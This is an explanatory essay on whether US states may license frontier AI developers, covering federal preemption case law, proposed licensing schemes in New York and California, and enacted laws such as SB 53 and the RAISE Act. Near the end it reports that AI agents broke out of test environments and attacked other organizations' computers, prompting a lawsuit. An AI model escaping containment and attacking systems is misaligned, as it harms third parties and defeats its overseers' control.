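# State Licensing of Frontier AI Developers Where Federal Law Is Silent or Conflicting

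## What a state license is and when federal law displaces it

In the United States, businesses get most of the permissions they need from states. States license doctors, electricians, insurers and casinos, mostly under laws that Congress had no part in. It is an open question whether they may also license the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Those companies train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois chose that threshold for their AI safety laws.

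Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law as of December 2026, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states moving ahead without one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal moves against state AI laws are Executive Order 14365, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. The bills that would displace state rules are still pending.

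So a state that licensed AI developers today would be acting where Congress has said very little and the president is hostile.

### A permission that an agency can withhold

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1824, in an opinion reproduced by Justia, that the word "license" means "permission or authority", which is still a good definition. An agency that licenses an activity can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it, and anyone who carries on the activity without permission breaks the law. Applicants must generally prove to the agency's satisfaction that they qualify, according to USLegal's *licensing by administrative agencies*.

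A scheme's name does little to determine whether it is a license. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, governs how federal agencies make decisions and defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, charters, memberships and even registrations. That definition binds federal agencies and not state legislatures, but it is a warning that a state could create a license under another name. For example, a "registration" that a state agency may refuse would be a license.

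Several lighter duties resemble licenses. A notice requirement obliges a company to tell an agency what it is doing but gives the agency no further role. Registration, in the sense relevant to AI laws, requires a company to file information with an agency that cannot refuse the filing on its merits, though the agency may be able to fine a company that never files. Certification means that someone attests that a product or person meets a standard. Where the law makes certification optional, a developer without it can still sell its product but cannot claim to be certified. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct and reports on it.

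These duties alone do not stop anyone from training or selling a model. Any of them becomes a license if the legislature adds that work may not begin until the agency accepts the filing or the auditor signs off. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, notes that Illinois requires developers to use outside evaluators, while California requires them only to disclose whether they used any. The Illinois duty is closer to a license, but it is still an audit requirement unless a bad result blocks the model's release.

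After the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which future models with serious security implications could be released only after being proven safe. That requirement would have been a license or something very like it. The order that the White House issued in June instead set up a voluntary framework, CSIS reports, in which companies may give the government access to a model before release. Because a company that declines can still release its model, the framework is not a license.

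Suppose a developer trains its models in one state and sells access to them in all fifty. The state with the data center requires a development license. The company may not start training a frontier model there until a state agency approves, and the agency can halt the work if the company breaks the license's conditions. Another state, where the company has customers but no computers, requires a deployment license. The company may not offer a frontier model to people in that state until its agency approves, wherever the model was trained.

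If a state agency refuses a development license, it may keep the model from the whole country, unless the developer trains it elsewhere, which it probably could do at some expense. Refusing a deployment license keeps the model only from that state's residents, provided the developer can identify them.

### Where the states get the power

A state can license something without specific authorization in the federal Constitution because it has the police power, the general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. Frazier and Langrée's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* lists professional licensing among the ordinary uses of this power, along with zoning and law enforcement. In the same 1824 opinion, Marshall described an "immense mass of legislation" that the states had never surrendered to the federal government, including inspection laws, quarantine laws,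 health laws and the rules for turnpikes and ferries.

State licenses of this kind often coexist with heavy federal regulation of the same industry. Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that states still license electricians, although Congress put the interstate wholesale electricity market under federal regulation in 1935. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it left state licensing requirements for pilots and aircraft in place. These examples are modest, since an electrician's license concerns one person's competence at a local job, but they show that a federal role in an industry is not by itself a reason for a state to stop licensing in it.

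Frazier and Langrée doubt that the police power extends to frontier AI. Supporters of strict state AI laws sometimes compare them to quarantines, which states have always been able to impose. Frazier and Langrée respond that a quarantine applies to people in or entering the state and directly lowers a known risk to them, whereas a rule about how a company trains a model does not very clearly do either. They expect state laws on training to be especially open to challenge because such laws would "invariably regulate interstate commerce".

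This argument has some force, more against the development license than the deployment license. Residents of the state with the data center face roughly the same risk from a model as people everywhere, and most of the people whom the state's license would protect, or deprive of a product, live elsewhere. Bullock, who argues against sweeping federal preemption, concedes that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that in an ideal world the federal government would be its main regulator, though he adds that the world is not ideal. These are reasons for Congress to act, but they do not forbid the states to act first. Whether the states may do so depends on when federal law displaces state law.

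### Three kinds of preemption, and a steamboat

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and there are three kinds.

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into a statute, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids the states to regulate airlines' rates, routes or services.
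- **Field preemption:** Federal law takes up a whole subject and leaves the states no room in it, as courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to do for the construction and operation of nuclear power plants.
- **Conflict preemption:** Nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve, as when a state shuts its harbor to a ship that the federal government has licensed to trade there.

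New York had granted Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton the exclusive right to run steamboats in its waters. The grant created a kind of private licensing scheme, under which the two men issued permits and seized boats that ran without them, as the National Archives' *Gibbons v. Ogden (1824)* recounts. Aaron Ogden held rights derived from theirs. Thomas Gibbons had no permission from New York, but he ran two steamboats, the Stoudinger and the Bellona, between New York and Elizabethtown, New Jersey. Each had a federal license under a 1793 act on the coasting trade (the carriage of goods and passengers between American ports).

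Ogden obtained an injunction, the highest court in New York upheld it, and Gibbons appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. Marshall saw no sense in the argument that the federal license gave a ship certain privileges but no right to sail anywhere in particular. The privileges of ships in the coasting trade were useless to a ship that could not carry on the trade, so Congress must have meant to authorize the voyage. Once Congress had authorized it, New York could not forbid it, because even a law within a state's acknowledged powers has to yield to a contrary act of Congress.

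In Gibbons v. Ogden, the Court declared New York's laws void only so far as they kept out vessels "licensed according to the laws of the United States". The National Archives summary overstates the decision by describing it as barring any state legislation that would interfere with Congress's right to regulate interstate commerce. Marshall found "great force" in the argument that Congress's power over interstate commerce excludes state regulation even when Congress does nothing, but he did not rest the judgment on it.

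Gibbons won because he had a federal license. No federal agency licenses the training or sale of frontier models, so a developer who objects to a state license cannot yet make Gibbons's argument. If Congress creates a federal license for frontier models, developers could make that argument, and federal law would likely displace both imagined state licenses unless Congress chose to preserve them.

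### What federal silence does

The modern case on federal inaction, Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine, arose from a boating death in 1995. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat on a lake on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, which made the outboard motor, in an Illinois court, arguing that a motor without a propeller guard was unreasonably dangerous. Part of the company's defense was that the federal government had considered requiring propeller guards and decided not to.

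Under the Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971, the Coast Guard can set safety standards for recreational boats. In 1988 it decided that propeller accidents deserved a special study, and a subcommittee of its advisory council spent 18 months on it. The subcommittee recommended against any regulation requiring propeller guards. It reasoned that a guard might prevent cuts but cause blunt injuries instead, that guards would reduce boats' power and speed, and that no simple design would fit all existing boats. The Coast Guard agreed in 1990. The Illinois Supreme Court treated this decision as equivalent to a ruling that no guard requirement was appropriate, and it held that federal law barred the suit.

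The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without a dissent in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that it was "quite wrong" to treat the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards as a regulation forbidding states to require them. The decision had left the law on guards unchanged. The Coast Guard had found that its accident data did not meet the strict criteria for a federal rule, but it had not found guards unsafe or decided that states should have no rule.

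The main lesson for AI favors the states. If a deliberate decision not to regulate, made after 18 months of study, leaves state law in place, then inaction by Congress is very unlikely to displace it.

A state should still be careful about relying on the case. Sprietsma's husband sued for damages under common law, the rules courts develop case by case, not under an Illinois statute about propellers. The Boat Safety Act expressly preempts any state "law or regulation" that sets a boat safety standard different from the federal one, but it also has a savings clause, which preserves liability at common law. The Court read the two provisions together and let the lawsuit proceed. It was much less encouraging about state statutes and regulations, allowing that the Act might be read to occupy the field for them. Because a license is created by statute and regulation, the Court's reasoning about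 the 1990 decision carries over to AI, but the result of the case carries over less well. The Federalist Society's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* commentary similarly notes that the next case will involve a different product and a different statute, and may come out differently.

Congress can write a statute that displaces state rules even where no federal rule exists. The day after the president signed the Boat Safety Act, the Secretary of Transportation exempted all existing state boating laws from preemption because he assumed that the Act's preemption clause would otherwise displace them immediately. There were no federal standards yet to replace them.

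Congress nearly did this for AI. A clause in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped the states from enforcing any law regulating AI models for ten years, without setting federal rules in place of those laws. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) argues that the clause strained the constitutional limits of preemption. The lack of federal rules doesn't seem to support that view, since the airline statute also took powers from the states without setting equivalent federal rules. Bullock is more convincing in saying that the clause was new because of its breadth. Like the Coast Guard's letter of 1990, the Senate's vote left the law as it was, so the states remained free to legislate.

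### The exception for a decision against regulation

A federal body can displace state law by declining to regulate, but only if it has determined that the area should be left unregulated. In the classic statement of this rule, *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), Justice William Brennan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a decision to forgo regulation may imply "an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated". Such a determination preempts state law just as a regulation would.

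People who quote this sentence against state laws sometimes omit that the state won the case. The Arkansas cooperative generated electricity and sold it wholesale to 17 smaller cooperatives, all in Arkansas. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission had ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the wholesale rates of such rural cooperatives. Nobody regulated those rates until 1979, when the Arkansas commission asserted jurisdiction over them. The cooperative argued that federal law barred the state from doing so.

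Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas commission. The Court found that the federal commission had stayed out because it read the statutes as giving another federal agency sole charge of these cooperatives. The federal commission had never decided as a matter of policy that their rates should go unregulated, and it had even urged Congress to give it jurisdiction over some of their activities. The Court also found no such policy in the Federal Power Act of 1935, which Congress had passed to fill a gap in regulation.

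The exception therefore depends on who declined to regulate and why. An opponent of a state AI license would have to show that somebody with authority from Congress had considered frontier AI and concluded, on the merits, that no government should regulate it. When Stevens restated the exception in *Sprietsma*, he tied it to "policies defined by Congress". The Trump administration has a policy against burdensome state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted it. In March 2026 the White House asked for legislation to create a "minimally burdensome national standard". One could argue that this request weighs against applying the exception, as the power commission's request for wider jurisdiction did in 1983, because officials seldom ask Congress for a rule they think the law already contains. No court has decided the question for AI, and the argument could fail if an agency with statutory authority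 over some part of AI made a reasoned finding against state regulation.

The Arkansas case also bears on Frazier and Langrée's worry about interstate commerce. The cooperative drew on a multistate power grid. The Court accepted that regulating its rates would have some effect outside Arkansas, but upheld the regulation because Arkansas had acted evenhandedly and the effect was incidental. An effect on interstate commerce therefore does not by itself invalidate a state regulation. However, the cooperative owned power plants in Arkansas and sold mostly to members there, so its business seems much more local than that of a frontier developer with customers in every state.

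Brennan wrote in a footnote to the opinion that the Court would face "a very different pre-emption question" if the federal commission or the courts later decided that the commission had jurisdiction. A state license that relies on Congress's silence may become invalid soon after Congress legislates. That could happen before long. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, though it is unclear what Congress will do with it.

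### When federal law is not silent

State licensing is easiest where federal law is silent, meaning that no federal statute or binding rule settles whether an AI activity is allowed.

When Congress has regulated part of an activity, a state can usually license the rest, but the boundary can be hard to find, and a court may consider the state's purpose as well as what the state did. For example, courts have held that the Atomic Energy Act displaces state laws "motivated by radiological concerns", Bullock notes, while many other state laws about nuclear plants remain in force. If Congress passed a statute on the safe training of AI models and displaced state law on the same subject, a state development license based on safety would be hard to defend, but a license condition about a data center's water supply, for instance, might be valid.

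Federal officials sometimes choose not to enforce a federal prohibition, as they largely have with state-licensed cannabis. They are using enforcement discretion, the power to decide whether to enforce a law and against whom. The prohibition stays in force, and a state license cannot lift it. The license means that the state will not punish the holder, but the federal government still can. New federal officials can start enforcing the prohibition without action by Congress. A business that depends on enforcement discretion is therefore less secure than one whose activity federal law does not address, even if both usually operate without federal interference.

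Finally, the federal government may license the same activity itself. This was Gibbons's situation, and it is the worst one for the state. The state license still does not fail automatically, because Congress may intend a business to hold both licenses. The dispute is then over what Congress meant the federal license to authorize.

Frontier AI is mostly in the first of these settings. Currently, no federal law expressly bars either imagined license, and no federal scheme for AI is thorough enough to occupy the field. No general federal rule on frontier models makes it impossible to hold a state license and obey federal law. The developer's more immediate trouble might come from the states themselves. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, complained at a December 2026 panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting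 the personal information they could use to do it. The two licensing states could create a similar conflict if one required the developer to keep detailed records of users' conversations as a condition of its license and the other required it to delete them. Preemption would not resolve that conflict, because the Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law but has no rule for conflicts between two states' laws.

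## Two proposals to license AI developers, in New York and California

Two proposed laws would have let a state agency hold up an AI developer's work. New York State Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced one as a bill in October 2023, and Alexander Oldham, a California resident with no experience with political campaigns, filed the other as a ballot initiative in December 2025. Neither became law, but both drafters had to specify who needs permission, for what, and what happens to a company that goes ahead without it, details that a hypothetical license can leave vague.

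### New York's license to operate

Vanel's first bill was A8195, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023). It never left committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). In January 2025 he introduced A3356, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), which keeps the earlier definitions almost word for word. Unlike the first bill, it had co-sponsors. It went to the same committee, Science and Technology. *A 3356*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legilist, lists no action after January 7, 2026.

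A3356 defines an advanced AI system as software that autonomously performs functions "traditionally requiring human intelligence", a definition that could include a chess program. A system is high-risk if it can significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, or physical or emotional well-being, or has significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. Some systems always qualify as high-risk, including those that manage health care, drive vehicles, score credit, run the water supply, profile people for advertising or help officials make decisions.

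The definition has no threshold for computing power or revenue. A frontier model would probably qualify, since it can do many of these things, but so would a credit-scoring program from a six-person company.

For nearly all high-risk systems, anyone may write and train the software without permission, but nobody may operate it in New York for its intended purpose without a license. A developer who builds a system in New York must also apply once the system is in use, even if it is used only in other states. The bill calls this a duty to register, but the state can refuse the application.

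Autonomous weapons are the exception. Their developers need a license before they start work, and they must first tell the state who is involved and how they will limit the risks. This is a true development license, but the state could grant very few of them, because another part of the bill bans nearly the same weapons. It bans autonomous weapons designed to do harm without meaningful human control, and it forbids the state to license them unless the state is the only user or closely oversees the project.

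New York's secretary of state, whose department already licenses barbers and real-estate brokers, would decide on applications. The bill's test for applicants would suit those trades too. The secretary may refuse a license if an applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" do not "command the confidence of the community". Applicants must name their officers and describe the system's known general uses. The bill does not require them to submit safety test results, though the secretary designs the form and could ask for them. Under the bill as written, the state would learn more about whether a company's managers are honest than about whether its model is dangerous.

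A 16-member council, chaired by the secretary, would give the secretary nonbinding advice on each application. The other members would be eleven state officials, such as the health commissioner and the attorney general, and four people from the AI industry. No seat is reserved for an independent AI researcher.

The bill leaves fee amounts to the department, which would set them according to the cost of enforcement, the size of the business and the risk it poses. Total fees would have to at least cover the cost of running the scheme. A company would need a supplemental license for each additional high-risk system it develops. A rejected applicant would get back the license fee but not the investigation fee.

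Once licensed, a company must set up an ethics and risk management board of at least five people, none of them an officer or director of the company. The board must report every year on all possible uses of the system, "likely or unlikely", which is a large task for a credit-scoring program and an infeasible one for a general-purpose model. The system must log each operation, and the company must store the logs for ten years and be able to shut the system down.

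The company also needs the secretary's written consent before it releases a version with new features or a new way of making decisions. If the secretary does not respond within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the company may go ahead. A rewrite that amounts to a new version gets the same scrutiny as a new application. The secretary has 180 business days (about eight months) to decide on it, and may be able to extend that by another 180 days.

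These rules apply to changes in "source code", which is a serious weakness in regulating frontier models. Much of what such a model can do depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and a developer can retrain a model without rewriting much code. The bill never mentions weights. A court might stretch "source code" to cover them, but a developer would have a decent argument that a newly trained model running on old code needs no approval.

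All developers and operators of high-risk systems, licensed or not, must follow a code of conduct with nine principles: respect, equity, accountability, care, trust, inclusivity, oversight, notice and safety. Some of the principles are very broad. Under "care", for example, AI systems should not harm individuals, society or the environment without legal justification. The breadth matters because the code is binding, and a company that breaks it can lose its license.

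The bill bans five kinds of system outright, at the development stage as well as in use:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behavior in harmful ways
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a law enforcement or self-defense purpose
- systems that predict what people will do and act on the prediction in ways that unjustifiably damage their liberty or other interests
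- systems that take or spread private data in violation of other laws
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

The penalties are uneven. A company that operates without a license owes a civil penalty of up to what it gained or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. Lying in an application is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both. Knowingly operating a banned system is a class D felony. An employee who lets the code of a high-risk financial system spread beyond anyone's control, even through negligence, commits a more serious class C felony. A careless programmer at a trading firm could therefore face a graver charge than someone who deliberately runs an illegal weapon, which seems hard to justify.

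### California's certificate

Oldham filed two initiatives on December 1, 2025. One would have created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public interest. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) described the other, number 25-0034, as giving an independent commission the power to license AI companies and to deny them a "capability expansion". A later Ballotpedia page, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, mentions "capability licenses".

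Oldham amended the text on January 5, 2026. In the final version, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), the commission issues "certifications" instead of "licenses."

A company has to meet three tests before the measure applies to it. First, its main location for frontier AI research must be in California, or at least 100 people there must work mainly on frontier AI. Second, it must meet two of six measures of size:

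- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training that uses more than 10^26 computing operations
- more than 500 AI employees worldwide

Third, the company must have a system above a capability threshold that the commission sets. Until the commission sets one, a system qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it can pass three of five professional exams (in law, medicine, accounting, engineering and finance), or if it can work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

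The commission would have seven members. The governor would appoint three, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker one each. Members would serve six-year terms and need expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety or the economics of technological change. Current employees of the regulated companies could not serve, and commissioners could not work for those companies for five years after leaving.

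Every covered company must register and write a Protection Plan, which explains how it will prevent or pay for five kinds of harm: lost jobs, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. The commission certifies a company for one year if its plan meets "Demonstrated Best Practices" in all five. A practice counts only if at least one covered company has already implemented it.

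Companies can operate without a certificate, but it matters when they want to make a capability expansion, a change that materially raises the risk of harm. Until the commission writes its own definition, the term covers training a model with more than 10^26 operations, adding more than five million California users within six months, and entering fields such as medical diagnosis for the first time. It also covers a 20 percent gain on certain benchmarks, but this test would soon be useless because a model that already scores 90 percent cannot gain another 20.

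A certified company gives 14 days' notice and goes ahead unless the commission issues an emergency order. An uncertified company gives 45 days' notice, and the commission can object or order a delay of up to 180 days. To order a delay, the commission must find that the company's plan is materially inadequate, that the inadequacy creates a material risk, that a certified company has shown how to do better, and that the delay is needed to keep the company from getting ahead of certified competitors. The commission may never delay the whole industry. If every developer neglects the same danger, it cannot use a delay order against any of them.

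So the certificate is not a license. Its main benefits are a shorter wait and protection from delay orders. However, another part of Oldham's measure would let the commission require a license. The commission may create a category of "High-Risk Expansion" that requires its approval before the company proceeds. If it did, a company would need the state's permission to train a sufficiently dangerous model, and the state could refuse. The measure does not define high-risk expansions, so the commission would decide how often developers needed permission.

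The commission could also order a company to stop in an emergency. Under the final text, it would need substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, of an imminent loss of human control, or of a company actively getting around required safety controls. At first, "catastrophic" would include an AI system causing ten deaths or being about to cause them. This standard is stricter than the one in CalMatters (2026), which described one of the proposed initiatives, apparently this one, as letting a commission slow or stop AI development if its members suspect a catastrophic risk. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 days.

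### What it would cost a developer to comply, or not to

The measure's annual assessment is up to 0.5 percent of a developer's revenue from users and customers in California, capped at $20 million. A developer earning $10 billion a year in the state would therefore pay at most $20 million, instead of $50 million without the cap. Any developer with more than $4 billion in California revenue would pay less than the full 0.5 percent. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the fiscal effects of California initiatives, mentions the 0.5 percent but not the cap.

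The office expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Two or three developers paying the maximum might cover most of that.

If the developer expands a model's capabilities in violation of a delay or emergency order, the commission can fine it up to 20 percent of its California revenue "during violation period". The maximum fine is $2 billion for a violation that lasts a full year and about $164 million for one that lasts 30 days. A company in a close race might decide that releasing a model a month early is worth the smaller fine.

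Its executives might be less willing, because those who knowingly authorize a violation, or knowingly fail to prevent one, are personally liable for up to $1 million per violation and have to give up their pay for the period. Willfully breaking an emergency order is a felony punishable by two to six years in prison if it creates a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. Knowingly lying to the commission about a system's capabilities or safety mechanisms carries the same sentence. Breaking an ordinary delay order is not a crime.

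Oldham withdrew the measure on February 26, 2026, before voters could decide on it. He had been allowed to collect signatures since February 4 and needed 546,651 of them by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). An initiative campaign in California cost nearly $8.5 million on average in 2024, Ballotpedia reports. In SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Oldham blames pressure from OpenAI, which followed the news that his stepbrother is a senior employee of its rival Anthropic. He says he wrote the proposals himself, with legal help from chatbots.

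A narrower California measure came closer to an outright license. Poornima Ramarao, the mother of a former OpenAI employee who died in 2024, proposed a state board to oversee research nonprofits that had converted into businesses or moved charitable assets into businesses. Any of these organizations developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding its technology. The measure failed in August 2026 for lack of signatures, according to the California Secretary of State.

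### Which rules govern development and which govern deployment

New York's bill mostly regulates deployment. The main license, the approval of new versions, the logs and the shutdown controls concern systems that are in use or about to be. The bill regulates development through the weapons license, the five bans and the code of conduct. The secretary can also order the creators of an unregistered system to stop developing it, but only if the system is already running.

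Oldham's measure covers both development and deployment, because either can involve a capability expansion. Expansions in development include training a larger model or giving a system the ability to modify itself, while those in deployment include signing up millions of Californians, moving into legal advice or weakening the safeguards on a released model. Publishing a model's weights also counts, and the company must have the risks assessed first.

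Under Vanel's bill, the developer that trains its models in one state and sells access in all fifty could train a frontier model in New York without a license, as long as the model was not a weapon or one of the other banned systems. It would need a license to operate any high-risk system in New York, even if it had trained the system elsewhere and only had customers there. The bill is therefore fairly close to the imagined deployment license, though its requirement depends on what a system can do and not on whether it is a frontier model.

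Oldham's measure differs from both imagined licenses because it depends on where a developer's researchers work. It would not cover a developer with a data center in California but only a few dozen AI staff there, or one with millions of Californian customers but no researchers in the state. This suits California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but it means that a competitor in Texas could sell Californians a similar model without registering. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response. Oldham anticipated that some would leave, and his text requires 90 days' notice before a company moves its main research operations out of the state.

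Training outside California is the hardest case. The commission could not make its approval conditional on changes to the training process unless the training took place on California infrastructure or used Californians' data unlawfully. It could, however, issue orders about activity outside the state that used California personnel. It could perhaps delay a training run in a Texas data center because engineers in San Francisco were directing it, but it could not tell them to train the model differently. A court would have to decide whether California may regulate out-of-state training even to that extent.

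Oldham also tried to limit federal preemption. Under his text, a federal law can displace the measure only if it expressly preempts state AI regulation or makes it impossible to obey both the federal law and the measure. This omits field preemption and the preemption of state laws that obstruct a federal purpose, and California voters cannot exempt a measure from either. The same section also makes the measure's requirements give way where they would "frustrate" federal ones, which is closer to the actual rule.

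### Should developers have to ask first?

The most prominent early call for licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. He was asking for a federal license, so his testimony is weak support for either state's draft. It does show that the head of a leading developer thought licensing was workable at the time.

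The main argument for requiring approval in advance is that some harm cannot be undone. Vanel's bill makes this argument in the findings that introduce its list of banned systems. Once somebody has created the code of a sufficiently destructive system, people outside New York and outside the United States may get hold of it, and no law or technology can then reliably stop them from misusing it. Fining the developer afterwards does not get the code back, and a lawsuit is no better if the damage is more than the developer can pay or if the people who would have sued are dead.

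If that is right, the state should intervene before anyone creates the system. Vanel's bill does this for the systems it bans, but it lets developers build everything else on the high-risk list first and apply for a license later. The findings also raise a problem for any state that acts alone. If code crosses borders so easily, New York gains little by preventing developers from writing it there while developers in other states remain free to do so. California could achieve more because so much of the industry's research happens there, but only while the researchers stay.

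Oldham's findings rest on a different principle, that companies should pay for the harm they cause instead of leaving workers and taxpayers to bear it. This is a good argument for liability or a tax, but it does not show that a company should have to wait for permission unless the harm is also irreversible or too large to compensate.

Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive who testified alongside Altman, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her approach works well for a credit-scoring program, which does no harm until a lender uses it. It works less well for a model that somebody might steal before its release, or that could do damage during testing, because a rule that begins at deployment would come too late to prevent either.

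Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, supported regulation but warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Rules might then keep out small companies that cannot afford to comply, while doing little to restrain large ones. Vanel's bill is vulnerable to this objection. The six-person credit-scoring company would need its own outside ethics board and ten years of logs, and the industry would have four seats on the council advising on the company's application.

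Oldham could reply that his measure exempts small companies and bars industry employees from the commission. Those provisions answer the worry about startups but not the one about capture, because the leading companies' own practices become the standard for certification. The commission can then delay an uncertified rival, partly to stop it from getting ahead of the leading companies. A company certified early would have a strong interest in keeping the standard close to its existing practices.

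Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that AI companies would outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific knowledge. New York's bill lets the department hire investigators and appoint advisory groups, but does not require anyone who decides on a license to know about AI. Oldham's measure is better on this point because it requires expert commissioners, draws its budget from the companies and allows salaries above the usual state levels. Even so, the commission's staff would generally have 45 days to judge an uncertified company's expansion, starting from the company's own assessment of the harm it might do.

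## What California, New York and Illinois have enacted, and California's plan for 2027

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires a developer to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. New York's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to file a statement with a state office and help fund that office. California may soon go further, as its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state adopt binding safety standards, state-licensed outside verifiers, and a power to shut down dangerous models.

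### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first serious attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they started training a frontier model, make sure they could shut the model down, and assess its risks. Outside auditors would have checked their safeguards. The bill set strict conditions on training but did not require a license, because developers would have decided whether they had met the conditions and no agency had to approve a protocol before training began.

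Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that settled for transparency. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

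SB 53 does not require a developer to file anything for approval before it starts work. The developer publishes its framework on its own website, and no official can reject the framework or revoke the developer's right to operate. If the developer publishes nothing, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but the law gives nobody the power to halt training in the meantime. Developers pay no fee under SB 53, so taxpayers pay for overseeing them.

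The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Because AI changes so quickly, regulating early may entrench a bad policy, but people may be left unprotected if the rules come late. Under SB 53, companies are left to design their own safeguards and disclose how well they work, and government bodies then check their claims.

This plan is reasonable if the evidence reaches the state. However, SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations' computers. The law is meant to keep officials informed about new dangers, but it may not have required companies to report these attacks, which are some of the most informative cases. Advocates of stricter rules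 want a lower threshold that would clearly cover them.

Without a licensing system, California has fewer ways to respond to the same incidents. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he claimed that a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A state that licensed OpenAI could have suspended the license or added conditions while the state investigated. California must instead persuade a court that the company broke the law, which could take years.

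### New York's statement and Illinois' audits

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles SB 53 in many ways but adds a filing requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also charters the state's banks. The developers pay fees to cover the office's costs.

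For a developer, the filing requirement works much like a license in that the company must deal with an agency before it can lawfully operate, must pay, and risks a civil penalty if it doesn't comply. It differs in that the office cannot refuse a statement because it thinks the company's model is dangerous. A reckless developer meets the requirement if it fills in the form truthfully and pays its share, whereas a bank's founders can submit a perfect application and still not get a charter.

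The disclosure statement is therefore a registration. The fees don't change this, because charging a fee doesn't give the government the power to refuse a filing. The fees do make the office more durable than one that has to ask the legislature for money every year, and they make the companies creating the risk pay for monitoring it.

New York could turn the registration into a license fairly easily. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would have the same office set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. A developer that fell short of the standards might only owe a penalty, so the standards alone would not be a license. If the legislature also let the office reject statements from developers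 whose frameworks didn't meet the standards, New York would have both a development license and a deployment license.

Illinois' SB 315 relies more on outsiders, requiring large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028, presumably at their own expense. An audit can reveal more than a disclosure statement, but a developer that receives a bad report can keep selling its model while it disputes it with the auditor or the state.

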